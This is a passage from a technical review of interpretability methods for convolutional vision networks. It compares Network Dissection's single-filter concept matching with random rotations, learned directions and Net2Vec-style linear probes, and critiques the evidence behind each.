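When both are trained on Places, ResNet detects about twice as many distinct objects as AlexNet but has eight times as many filters. It detects one distinct object for every 24 filters, compared with one for every six in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks, and VGG scores highest when they divide the count by the number of filters. They prefer the plain count because it measures how many different concepts a network covers. That is a fair reason, but it means "more interpretable" describes the layer as a whole and not a typical filter in it.

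Layer size can't explain the whole ranking, because VGG-16's last convolutional layer matches more concepts than GoogLeNet's with fewer filters (512). But VGG-16's filters don't outline concepts any more accurately. Among the strongly matching filters that the project page shows for five concepts, VGG-16's top score is lower than GoogLeNet's for houses (0.070 against 0.137), trains, plants and aeroplanes, and almost equal for dogs.

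In the table, 42% of the last-layer filters in the ImageNet version of ResNet and 38% in the Places version pass the cutoff for objects alone. Another of Freiesleben's objections, that only a small fraction of ResNet's filters pass, is therefore wrong for that layer. He is right that many filters share a label. The Places version has about nine detectors for every object it detects, and by his count up to 37 of its filters are aeroplane detectors. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of just 0.08 in ResNet-152 between the number of detectors for an object and their average IoU, so having more detectors for an object did not mean having better ones.

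To test the effect of width more directly, Bau, Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 filters, removed the fully connected layers, averaged each conv5 map to one number and connected those numbers directly to the output. When trained on Places365, this network had an accuracy within about half a percentage point of the standard version's, but its conv5 had many more unique detectors. Widening every convolutional layer except the first increased the number of detectors throughout the network.

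Increasing the width further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 filters, added few new concepts. If chance matches explained the first gain, the count should have kept rising, because each extra filter is another chance to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that scene classification needs only a limited number of them. Broden's fixed vocabulary could also limit the count. The experiment changed the end of the network as well as the width, so width may not account for all of the first gain.

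Later work found no evidence that bigger or newer networks have more understandable filters. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two further images activated it more. With natural photographs, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing.

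Most differences between the networks were not statistically significant, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The scores also fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used images with less extreme activations. This test measures whether people can predict a unit's response, not whether the response overlaps with a labelled concept, so ResNet may still match the most Broden concepts. But matching more concepts evidently doesn't make a network's average filter easier to understand.

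### Training task

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. In the workshop paper, switching from ImageNet to Places raised the count of distinct objects from 21 to 40 for AlexNet, but only from 75 to 84 for ResNet, whose total number of object detectors fell. Bau and colleagues suggest that object detectors are more useful in a scene network because recognising a scene depends on several objects at once.

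Broden's labels may account for some of the difference. The most common detectors in the ImageNet networks are for dogs, and ImageNet has many breeds to tell apart. Filters for two different breeds would both get the label "dog" and count only once. Scene networks are more likely to detect things that have separate labels in Broden, such as beds, lamps and sofas.

The 2017 work also compared self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels. One was trained to restore the colours of grey photographs, another to put shuffled pieces of an image back in place, and another to predict the sound that went with a video frame. The journal version covers 12 such networks, nearly all based on AlexNet. They had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels.

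The exceptions make sense given the tasks. The sound network had some detectors for objects and parts, and recognising people and cars would help it predict sounds. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, because its input was grey. Bau and colleagues propose that filters come to represent whatever concepts the training task requires. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it would be hard to predict which concepts a jigsaw puzzle requires.

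Object detectors can form in a network trained without labels from a fixed list of classes. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to caption photographs and found many object detectors in its last layer. Captions are still human descriptions, so Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) provided stronger evidence in *UniMoCo*, where they ran Network Dissection on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with and without labels. They trained the label-free network with MoCo v2, which teaches a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph and different outputs for different photographs. This network had more detectors than the one trained on labels in the usual way.

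The 2020 study found object detectors in a network trained, again without labels, to generate pictures of kitchens. One of its middle layers had 19 filters that matched objects and 41 that matched parts. The shortage of object detectors in 2017 seems to reflect the tasks and networks of the time rather than a general limit of learning without labels.

Other training choices had smaller or less obvious effects. Three AlexNets trained from different random initial weights had similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, considerably reduced the number of unique detectors.

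Bau and colleagues also tracked conv5 of an AlexNet during training on Places205. Object and part detectors started to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the training set. One filter matched roads before it matched cars, and another matched roads before it matched aeroplanes. Since cars and aeroplanes are often on tarmac, these filters may have picked up the background first.

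A filter's label often changes when the network learns a new task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 filters in conv5 kept their labels. They sorted the other 117 by what the old and new concepts had in common: 47 pairs shared a similar shape, 31 a texture and 18 a colour. Only 13 were similar kinds of object, and eight had no clear similarity. One filter's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. The filter may have responded to something like white, streaky texture both before and after retraining, with "dog" and "waterfall" as the closest available labels.

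## Whether single filters are better units than arbitrary directions

Network Dissection scores filters one at a time, which assumes that a single filter is the right unit to label with a concept. But each filter in the next layer combines many activation maps, so the network could just as well store a concept in a particular weighted combination of filters.

Researchers call such a mix a direction. At any location, a layer with $n$ filters produces $n$ values, which form a vector $x$. A direction is a list of $n$ weights $v$, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and its response is

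$$v \cdot x = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k x_k$$

Suppose a direction has a weight of 0.8 on one filter, 0.6 on another and 0 on the rest. Where those two filters have values of 5 and 10, the direction's response is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Computing any direction's response at every location gives a map, which a researcher can threshold and score just like a single filter's map.

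### The challenge from random mixes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether single filters differ from other directions. They picked the images that produced the highest response in a single unit, using only images the network had not trained on, and then did the same for random directions. They ran the comparison on AlexNet and on a CNN trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

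In both networks, the images with the highest activations along a random direction had as much in common as those with the highest activations for a single unit. For example, one MNIST unit responded most strongly to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

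If single filters are no better as units than arbitrary directions, naming filters is arbitrary. A layer of 256 filters has infinitely many directions, and there would be as much reason to name nearly any of them as to name a filter. A list of filter names would mostly reflect the researcher's choice to look at filters.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, without independent raters or counts. MNIST has only ten digits, so the top images for almost any direction will look alike. Similar pictures also produce similar vectors, so a direction that responds strongly to one picture tends to respond strongly to others like it. As with the filters that people named by hand, the top images don't show which images produce weaker responses.

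### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with IoU. They replaced the 256 conv5 filters of an AlexNet trained on Places205 with 256 random perpendicular directions. To get these, they filled a 256-by-256 matrix with random numbers and applied the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which turns the columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1. The resulting matrix, $Q$, is a random rotation. Each rotated map mixes all 256 original maps, with weights of about 1/16 in size, because the squares of the 256 weights must add up to 1.

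The rotation loses no information, since multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$ undoes it. If $f$ stands for the network up to conv5 and $g$ for the rest, then

$$g(f(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x))$$

so a network that receives the rotated layer and first applies $Q^T$ gives exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn to use rotated features. They froze an AlexNet trained on Places365 up to pool5 and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original features and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

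Yet the rotated conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and the count fell gradually as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The count dropped in both, but more in the Places network, which had more detectors before rotation.

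The journal version also helps explain the 2013 result. For heads, the top images of the best rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single filter's. A random direction's top images can therefore look as good as a filter's even when the direction matches the concept less well.

### What the fall in detectors shows

Bau and colleagues use the experiment to choose between two hypotheses. Either interpretable concepts lie in most directions, and filters get names only because almost any direction would, or training lines concepts up with individual filters. The argument for the special status of filters has four steps:

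1. If concepts lay in most directions, a random rotation would change which concepts the layer matches, but not how many.
2. The rotation reduced the number by 80%.
3. Concepts therefore do not lie in most directions.
4. The filters are therefore the units in which the network represents concepts.

Step 1 depends on the count being a fair comparison of filters and mixes of filters. The score uses only the top 0.5% of responses and only Broden's concepts, so it would miss a concept that a direction represents in some other way. But the same limits apply to single filters, and they seem unlikely to explain an 80% fall in the count. Step 3 therefore seems sound for this network.

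Step 4 does not follow, because random mixes are a very weak comparison for single filters. Bau and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with the second hypothesis. Suppose the network represents wheels in the direction from the earlier example, with weights of 0.8 on filter A and 0.6 on filter B. Filter A is then 37 degrees from the wheel direction, while a typical random direction is more than 80 degrees from it. Filter A would probably pass as a wheel detector, and most random directions would fail. The rotation would therefore reduce the count, as it did in the real experiment, even though the best wheel detector was a mix of two filters.

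The gradual fall under partial rotation also doesn't establish whether filters are the best units, since it shows that directions near a filter can match concepts too. To find out, researchers need to compare filters with directions found by search.

### Why ReLU might favour filters

There is also a theoretical reason to expect filters to be special. ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, acts on each filter separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes to a layer can pass through this step. They looked for every invertible matrix $A$ that has a matching matrix $B$ such that

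$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

When such a $B$ exists, the next layer can compensate for the change, so the network's output does not change. For ReLU, the only such matrices are those that reorder the filters, multiply each by a positive number, or do both.

Rotating filters before ReLU can give a different result from rotating them afterward. Suppose two filters have values of 4 and −2 at one location and 4 and −3 at another. ReLU turns both pairs into 4 and 0. Doubling the first filter gives 8 and 0 whether we do it before or after ReLU, and the order doesn't matter for swapping the filters either. If we instead replace the filters with their difference and their sum, we rotate each pair by 45 degrees and stretch it. Before ReLU, this gives 6 and 2 at the first location and 7 and 1 at the second, and ReLU leaves these values unchanged. But if we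 apply ReLU first, both locations have values of 4 and 0, so no later step can separate them.

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the layer's output and then undoing the rotation. AlexNet could not have learned their rotated layer, because random mixes of the layer's maps produce negative values and a layer that ends in ReLU never does.

Godfrey and colleagues compared the two kinds of change in a five-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered one layer's weights before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training set). The network's accuracy, initially about 87%, fell much less after they reordered and rescaled the filters than after they applied a random rotation.

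They also prove that these symmetries single out only the directions of individual filters and their negatives. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix would be a symmetry, so the symmetries would not single out any set of directions.

This is a reason to expect training to treat single filters differently from combinations of filters, but it does not show that a filter will match a concept people can name. Godfrey and colleagues present the link to interpretability as speculation and test it separately.

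### Removing the ReLU

For that test, they repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it). The second was a ResNet-50 they had trained without this ReLU, which reached 76.1% accuracy. The third was a ConvNeXt of similar design, which also has no activation function at that point. They plotted how the share of units that passed the 0.04 cutoff changed as the rotation grew.

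In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share fell, as it had in AlexNet. In the modified version it stayed about the same, and in ConvNeXt it rose. These results support the idea that ReLU gives filters their advantage. The modified ResNet-50 is better evidence than ConvNeXt, which differs from a ResNet in many other ways.

The result has two weaknesses. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching filters to begin with, so the share of matching filters could not fall much. The theory would predict this low starting share, because filters in these networks should be no better than random directions. But it doesn't explain why the share rose in ConvNeXt, since without a preferred set of directions the share should have stayed the same.

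The measurements inside the residual blocks are harder to interpret. According to the main text, the share rose with rotation in these blocks of the modified ResNet-50. The appendix describes the same experiment on both versions and reports a rise without limiting it to the modified one. A rise in the ordinary network, at a layer that ends in ReLU, would count against the explanation.

A different experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that individual filters capture much of what separately trained networks learn in common, but that some of it appears only in mixes of filters. They trained pairs of the five-layer CNN from different random starting weights, to an accuracy of about 91%, and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the join could only reorder and rescale filters, the combined network came within 10% of the originals' accuracy at all but one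 layer. When the join could use any weighted mix of filters, the combined network nearly matched the originals.

### Batch normalisation

The symmetry argument also bears on the finding that batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of unique detectors in AlexNet. The network's accuracy did not fall; it was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% without batch normalisation. Bau and colleagues conjecture that batch normalisation "whitens" the layer's activations, making it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. This would have a similar effect to their random rotation.

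They did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Full whitening removes correlations between filters, while batch normalisation only shifts and rescales each filter separately. Godfrey and colleagues show that batch normalisation allows some additional rescaling of a ReLU network's filters without changing the network's output, but rescaling doesn't mix filters. Batch normalisation could still affect training in a way that favours mixes. But if it reliably did so, it would be odd that ResNet, which uses batch normalisation throughout, ranks first by unique detectors.

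### Filters against learned directions

Later researchers have mostly looked for better directions rather than argued for single filters. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, writes that some individual neurons seem to encode specific concepts, but many others have no clear match. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this lack of a clear match as one of the main reasons for preferring directions, along with researchers often being able to find directions that encode a single feature. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, argue that superposition, in which one unit responds to a mixture of unrelated patterns, can undermine explanations based on single neurons.

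Instead of testing a random rotation, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for a rotation that would make a layer easier to interpret, without using any concept labels. They reasoned that a patch of an image usually shows only one of several competing concepts, such as a car, a plane or the sky, so a good set of directions should have only a few active at each location. Starting from the filters, they adjusted the directions to meet this goal and penalized any direction that was hardly ever active.

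They then labelled both the filters and the learned directions with Broden and computed two scores on images held back from the search. One adds up the IoU of every direction. The other includes only the best direction for each concept, so duplicates don't raise it.

| Network | Training images | Total IoU, compared with filters | IoU over distinct concepts, compared with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
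| ResNet-18 | Places365 | higher | higher |
| AlexNet | Places365 | higher | higher |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | higher | higher |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | ImageNet | higher | about equal |

Doumanoglou and colleagues also learned directions without the penalty in two networks, and in both the directions had a much lower total IoU than the filters. Making activations sparse is therefore not enough for a rotation to improve on filters.

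The comparison may have favored the learned directions because their activation thresholds were also learned, while the filters kept the usual threshold at the top 0.5% of values. The size of the active region limits the IoU a concept can reach, so some of the gain may come from the thresholds. A fairer test would also fit a threshold for each filter. Still, the learned directions did better in seven of the eight comparisons, which makes it doubtful that filters are the best units, even if they are far better than random directions.

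A rotation also can't produce more directions than the layer has filters. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their rotation, which was learned without labels, with 660 directions they trained on labelled objects and parts, one per concept, in layers of 512 filters. These 660 directions could not all be perpendicular, but the average angle between them was about 86 degrees in ResNet-18 and 88 in VGG-16. They did much better than the rotation on the score for distinct concepts.

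## Learned linear probes that combine many filters

The directions that matched the most distinct concepts in that comparison were learned from labelled examples, one direction per concept. Such a direction is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's filter responses trained to predict where or whether a concept is present. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained probes for nearly every concept in Broden and compared each with the best single filter.

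One reason to combine filters is that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene. For example, AlexNet's conv5 has 256 filters, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. If a network represents more concepts than it has filters, it must encode some of them in combinations of filters.

The network can distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, more than conv5 has filters. Combinations of filters therefore probably matter, even if the network doesn't need most of Broden's concepts. This doesn't establish which concepts the combinations encode or how many filters each concept takes.

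### The segmentation probe

The segmentation probe predicts where a concept is. It has one weight per filter, and Fong and Vedaldi trained one for each of the 682 concepts with labelled pixels. They apply the usual activation threshold to every filter, which turns each map into a grid of ones and zeros. At each location, the probe adds up the weights of the active filters:

$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

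The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where filter $k$ is active and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The probe marks a location as showing the concept if $M$ is above 1/2, which happens exactly when the sum is positive.

The single-filter method is a special case of the linear probe. If one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, $M$ is 0.73 where that filter is active and 0.5 elsewhere, so the probe marks the filter's active region. To compare the two methods fairly, Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single filter on training images and scored both methods on held-out images.

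The sum has no constant term, so $M$ is always 1/2 where no filter is active. Such locations are common because each filter is active at only 0.5% of locations. In their version of AlexNet, conv1 has 64 filters, so an average of 0.32 filters are active at each location. At least 68% of locations in conv1 therefore have no active filter, and no choice of weights could make the probe mark them.

The threshold also discards the strength of each response. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) describes the threshold as a way to remove small, noisy activations. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues leave it out of their version of the probe in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025).

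Training runs for 30 epochs on photographs that contain the concept. Most pixels in these photographs are still background, so the loss gives the concept's pixels more weight. If the concept covers 5% of an average image, its pixels get a weight of $\alpha = 0.95$ and the others 0.05, so one concept pixel counts as much as 19 background pixels.

Fong and Vedaldi call this loss a weighted binary cross-entropy. For a pixel with label $L$ (1 on the concept, 0 elsewhere), that would be

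$$-\big[\alpha\, L \log M + (1-\alpha)(1-L)\log(1-M)\big]$$

but the formula they print has no logarithms. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, include the logarithms in the classification probe's loss and do not correct the segmentation formula. This may not be a misprint, because Schwalbe and colleagues describe the original loss as "intersection-based" and less stable than cross-entropy. The choice affects training: cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake without limit, while the printed formula caps the cost of any one pixel. It is unclear which version produced the published scores.

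### A wheel probe with three filters

Suppose a layer has three filters. Filter A responds to round shapes, B to tyre rubber and C to road signs. A linear probe trained on photographs of wheels gives them weights of 1.5, 1 and −2. The wheels in the test photographs cover 100 cells of the activation map.

| Active filters | Sum | $M$ | Marked as wheel? | Cells on wheels | Cells elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
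| A and B | 2.5 | 0.92 | yes | 30 | 0 |
| A only | 1.5 | 0.82 | yes | 20 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0.73 | yes | 20 | 10 |
| A and C | −0.5 | 0.38 | no | 0 | 40 |
| none | 0 | 0.50 | no | 30 | all the rest |

The probe marks 80 cells, 70 of them on wheels, so its IoU is 70/110, or 0.64. Filter A alone scores 50/140, or 0.36, because it also responds to round road signs. Filter B alone scores 50/110, or 0.45.

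Most of the probe's advantage comes from filter C's negative weight. If that weight were 0, the probe would also mark the 40 cells of round road signs, and its IoU would fall to 70/150, or 0.47. Filter C therefore helps the probe find wheels even though it is never active on one.

### The classification probe

The classification probe predicts only whether the concept is somewhere in the image. It uses each filter's average activation, $\bar{A}_k(x)$, without a threshold, and adds a constant $b$:

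$$f(x;w,b) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k \bar{A}_k(x)\Big)$$

The classification probe needs no masks, so Fong and Vedaldi could include scenes and textures, for a total of 1,189 concepts. During training, they sampled images with and without the concept equally often. They measured accuracy on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%.

To test smaller groups of filters, they ranked the filters by the absolute size of their weights, kept the top few and trained a new probe on those alone.

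### Probes against single filters

The table shows how often the probe equalled or beat the best single filter on held-out images, for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Even for colours, combinations of filters scored up to four times as high as single filters. Across all concepts, the biggest gains were about 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy.

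Still, segmentation probes did worse than a single filter for about a quarter of the concepts at conv5. A probe can match any single filter, so these failures must come from how it was trained. Fong and Vedaldi attribute some of them to overfitting on concepts with few training images, mostly between 10 and 100. They attribute others to concepts that covered less than 1% of an average image, which made training unstable on the coarse maps of later layers. Lack of data also explains most classification failures. Of the 133 at conv5, 103 were for concepts with 20 or fewer positive training images.

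This makes the decline from 91.6% to 75.7% hard to interpret. Single filters in later layers may match concepts better, leaving less for a probe to improve. But conv5 maps are also much coarser than conv1 maps, which makes small concepts harder to learn.

Map coarseness also affects comparisons between networks. GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, which has 7-by-7 maps, scored lower on segmentation than VGG-16's, which has 14-by-14 maps. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14-by-14 maps scored higher than VGG-16's last convolutional layer.

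Fong and Vedaldi also tested five self-supervised AlexNets, including one that learned from sound and one that learned by tracking objects in video. Combining filters multiplied the score by five or six in these networks, compared with two to four in networks trained on labels. They take this to mean that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more filters, which is plausible, but the ratio can also be high just because the single-filter score is low. A probe that raises IoU from 0.01 to 0.05 achieves a fivefold gain but is still poor.

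### How many filters a concept needs

At conv5, segmentation scores peaked with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification usually needed more filters. Scores for most categories levelled off at about 50, though scenes came close to their best score with 15.

These figures show how many filters worked best with this training method, not how many the network uses for a concept. Scores for parts and materials fell when the probe had more filters than the best-scoring number. A larger probe can always set the extra weights to zero, so the fall must come from overfitting or poor optimisation. With more photographs, a different number might have scored best. Ranking filters by weight may also miss a smaller group that would work just as well.

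Averages by category hide large differences between concepts. Performance on aeroplanes and sofas kept improving as the probe used more filters, while performance on birds and cows peaked early. For bottles and chairs, one filter worked best. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the bottle and chair probes overfitted, partly because the images for these concepts came from more than one of Broden's source datasets.

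### Images where the best filter misses the concept

Fong and Vedaldi also computed IoU for each image separately. For dogs and trains, the best single filter scored zero on many images that contained them, often because no activation passed the threshold.

The threshold makes it almost inevitable that a single filter will miss some examples of a common concept. A 13-by-13 map has 169 cells, and the threshold leaves 0.5% of them active, or 0.85 cells per image on average. If a filter usually activates ten cells at a time, it can be active in only about one image in 12. If dogs appear in more images than that, the filter will be inactive in some of them.

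The summed IoU does count these images, because every missed dog pixel enlarges the union, although Fong and Vedaldi write that it does not consider them. But the sum doesn't show how the misses are distributed. If the dogs are the same size, a filter that outlines half the dogs perfectly and misses the rest gets the same score as one that covers half of every dog.

To show more than a filter's best cases, they sort the images with non-zero IoU and display one from each tenth of the ranking. For dogs and aeroplanes, the probe's masks were informative even near the bottom, while the single filter's made sense only towards the top. This is fairer than showing only the strongest activations, but it leaves out the images that scored zero, so readers also need to know how many there were.

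A filter's most activating images can also fail to show a concept that the filter helps detect. Filter 96 was the best single filter for trains, but its 26 most activating images contained no trains. Most of the images that best matched the train probe made sense, although the matches also included buses and a washing machine.

### Concept vectors

Fong and Vedaldi scaled each probe's concept vector to length 1 and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The nearest neighbours of "wheel" at conv5 depended on the task:

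| Segmentation | Similarity | Classification | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 0.86 | headlight | 0.66 |
| motorbike | 0.66 | car | 0.53 |
| carriage | 0.54 | bicycle | 0.52 |
| wheelchair | 0.53 | road | 0.51 |
| water wheel | 0.48 | licence plate | 0.49 |

The segmentation neighbours are things with wheels, while the classification neighbours include things that tend to appear in the same photographs. A classification probe can use roads and headlights as evidence of a wheel, since it doesn't have to locate the wheel. The segmentation similarities may partly reflect overlapping labels. Most of a bicycle's area is close to its wheels, so on a coarse map the bicycle and wheel probes have to mark many of the same cells.

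Adding and subtracting vectors also gave some sensible results. The nearest concept to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", and the nearest to "tree" minus "wood" was "plant". But the similarity for "sky" was only 0.17, and the closest of 682 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.2 to any given vector. "Sky" would still be very unlikely to come first by chance, but Fong and Vedaldi show only four such sums and don't report how often others fail.

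They also checked whether filters that match a concept well on their own get larger weights in its probe. After replacing negative weights with zero, they found a significant correlation between the weights and single-filter IoU for 47% of concepts at conv1 and 82% at conv5. Part of this rise may come from conv5 having more filters. With its 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough to be significant at the level they used, compared with about 0.32 for conv1's 64. The result supports a loose link between the two measures, but the test leaves out negative weights, which can matter, as filter C's did in the wheel example.

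### Photographs without the concept

Net2Vec trains and scores its segmentation probes only on photographs that contain the concept, so neither step penalizes a probe for marking cells in other photographs. Suppose the three-filter wheel probe is also run on photographs of kitchens, where dinner plates activate filter A on 500 cells. It would mark all of these as wheels. Its IoU over all the photographs would be 70/610, or 0.11, but by Net2Vec's method it would still be 0.64. Filter B, which does not respond to plates, would keep its IoU of 0.45 and so score higher than the probe over all the photographs.

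Training on kitchens as well would probably have lowered A's weight, so this doesn't mean that single filters are better. But Net2Vec's segmentation scores don't measure how well a probe separates wheels from everything else, and they can't be compared directly with Network Dissection's scores, which include photographs without the concept. The classification results are more reassuring, because those probes do train on photographs without the concept and still usually beat the best filter.

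### Cues from the background

Photographs without the concept don't solve the problem if their backgrounds also differ from those in photographs with the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained classification probes for 148 of Broden's objects, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected 50 photographs that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object and trained a second probe to recognise them. None of the second probe's training photographs contained the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe.

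Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the object. Their experiment probably overstates this reliance, because the first probe selected the second one's training images. If the first probe misclassified cows as horses, the second would learn to detect legs and muzzles, which horses also have. The two probes' vectors would then point in similar directions, as they did in the experiment (average cosine similarity 0.62), even if the first probe used no background cues.

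In another, more convincing test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images that did not contain the object. The accuracy of classification probes with one weight per filter fell from 85% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of probes trained on masks fell from 73% to 61%. Unnatural-looking composites may explain some of the fall, but they should have affected both kinds of probe.

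Training with masks can lead probes to rely on other shortcuts. For cars, the classification probes often responded to wheels and stretches of road, while the mask-trained probes tended to respond to textures such as shiny metal. The 2021 paper *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* relays a related warning that a mismatch between the size of a concept and the probe's receptive field can lead to predictions based only on texture.

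Schwalbe and colleagues tested Net2Vec's approach more directly. They trained segmentation probes with a cross-entropy loss on seven networks, using 20 concepts from Pascal and 50 from ImageNet, and pasted the test objects onto different kinds of background. For boats, IoU was 38% lower than average in front of machinery and 14% higher by water. But it was also 18% higher in fields, so the probe did not simply associate boats with water. Cluttered backgrounds may just be harder to segment.

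The paper warns that probes could miss animals on roads. Its figures give this little support, at least for the Net2Vec probes trained on Pascal, whose scores for cows, horses, sheep and dogs on roads were all within about 1% of average. Retraining provides stronger evidence of background bias. Probes trained with random backgrounds had clearly different concept vectors and did better on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs.

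### Control tasks

Even a probe that doesn't rely on the background may find a concept that the network doesn't use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, points out that researchers can successfully train probes on activations that have no causal connection to the output. For example, conv5 might preserve the colour of a car even if no later layer uses it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a related problem in language models, which is that a probe's score may reflect its own ability to learn rather than what the model represents. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are meaningless, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus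 its accuracy on this control task. If a probe does almost as well on the control task, its score on the real task is weak evidence about what the model represents.

Net2Vec has no control task, and this one would need changes to work for images. Words recur in new sentences, so memorising their labels helps on held-out text, but photographs don't recur like this. Random labels for photographs would only show how much a probe can memorise. A probe with 256 weights and a constant can generally fit any set of yes-or-no labels for up to 257 photographs, so a perfect fit to the training data means little. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got a perfect fit for all 148 of their objects. Scoring on held-out photographs already guards against such memorisation.

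A closer equivalent would use arbitrary groups of concepts, such as "toaster, zebra or staircase". A researcher would train a probe to segment the group, then test it on new photographs of the same three things. The group would need to appear in about as many photographs as "wheel" and cover a similar area. If probes did as well on the group as on wheels, the wheel score would not show that the layer represents wheels as a single concept, because the probe could be assembling the concept from separate pieces.

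Running the same probes on an untrained network would be another useful control because it would show how much of the score comes from training the network. But neither control would show whether the network uses the concept. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

### Linking concept vectors to the network's output

Two other methods from 2018 connect concept vectors to the classes that a network predicts, which Net2Vec doesn't do. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), by Kim and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random images. For each image of a class, it then calculates whether a small step along the resulting vector would raise the score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues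 applied TCAV to ResNet-50, the "dog" vector scored about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, starts from the weights that the final layer uses for a class. It approximates them as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder, then uses this sum to divide the score for an image among the concepts. With either method, if the "wheel" vector also encodes roads, the results may attribute the effect of roads to wheels.

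### How stable concept vectors are

A concept vector can also change when a researcher repeats the training. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) trained each probe 15 times from different starting conditions. They used six CNNs, three classifiers and three object detectors. Their stability score multiplies the average similarity between the vectors by how well the probes separate the concepts.

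Vectors with one weight per filter, as in Net2Vec, were the most stable overall. In the last ResNet-50 layer tested, their average similarity between runs was 0.87, compared with 0.65 for vectors with a separate weight for each filter at each position, as in the original TCAV. Vectors with one weight per position, which ignore the differences between filters, were the worst at separating concepts. This supports the idea that concepts are encoded mainly by which filters respond.

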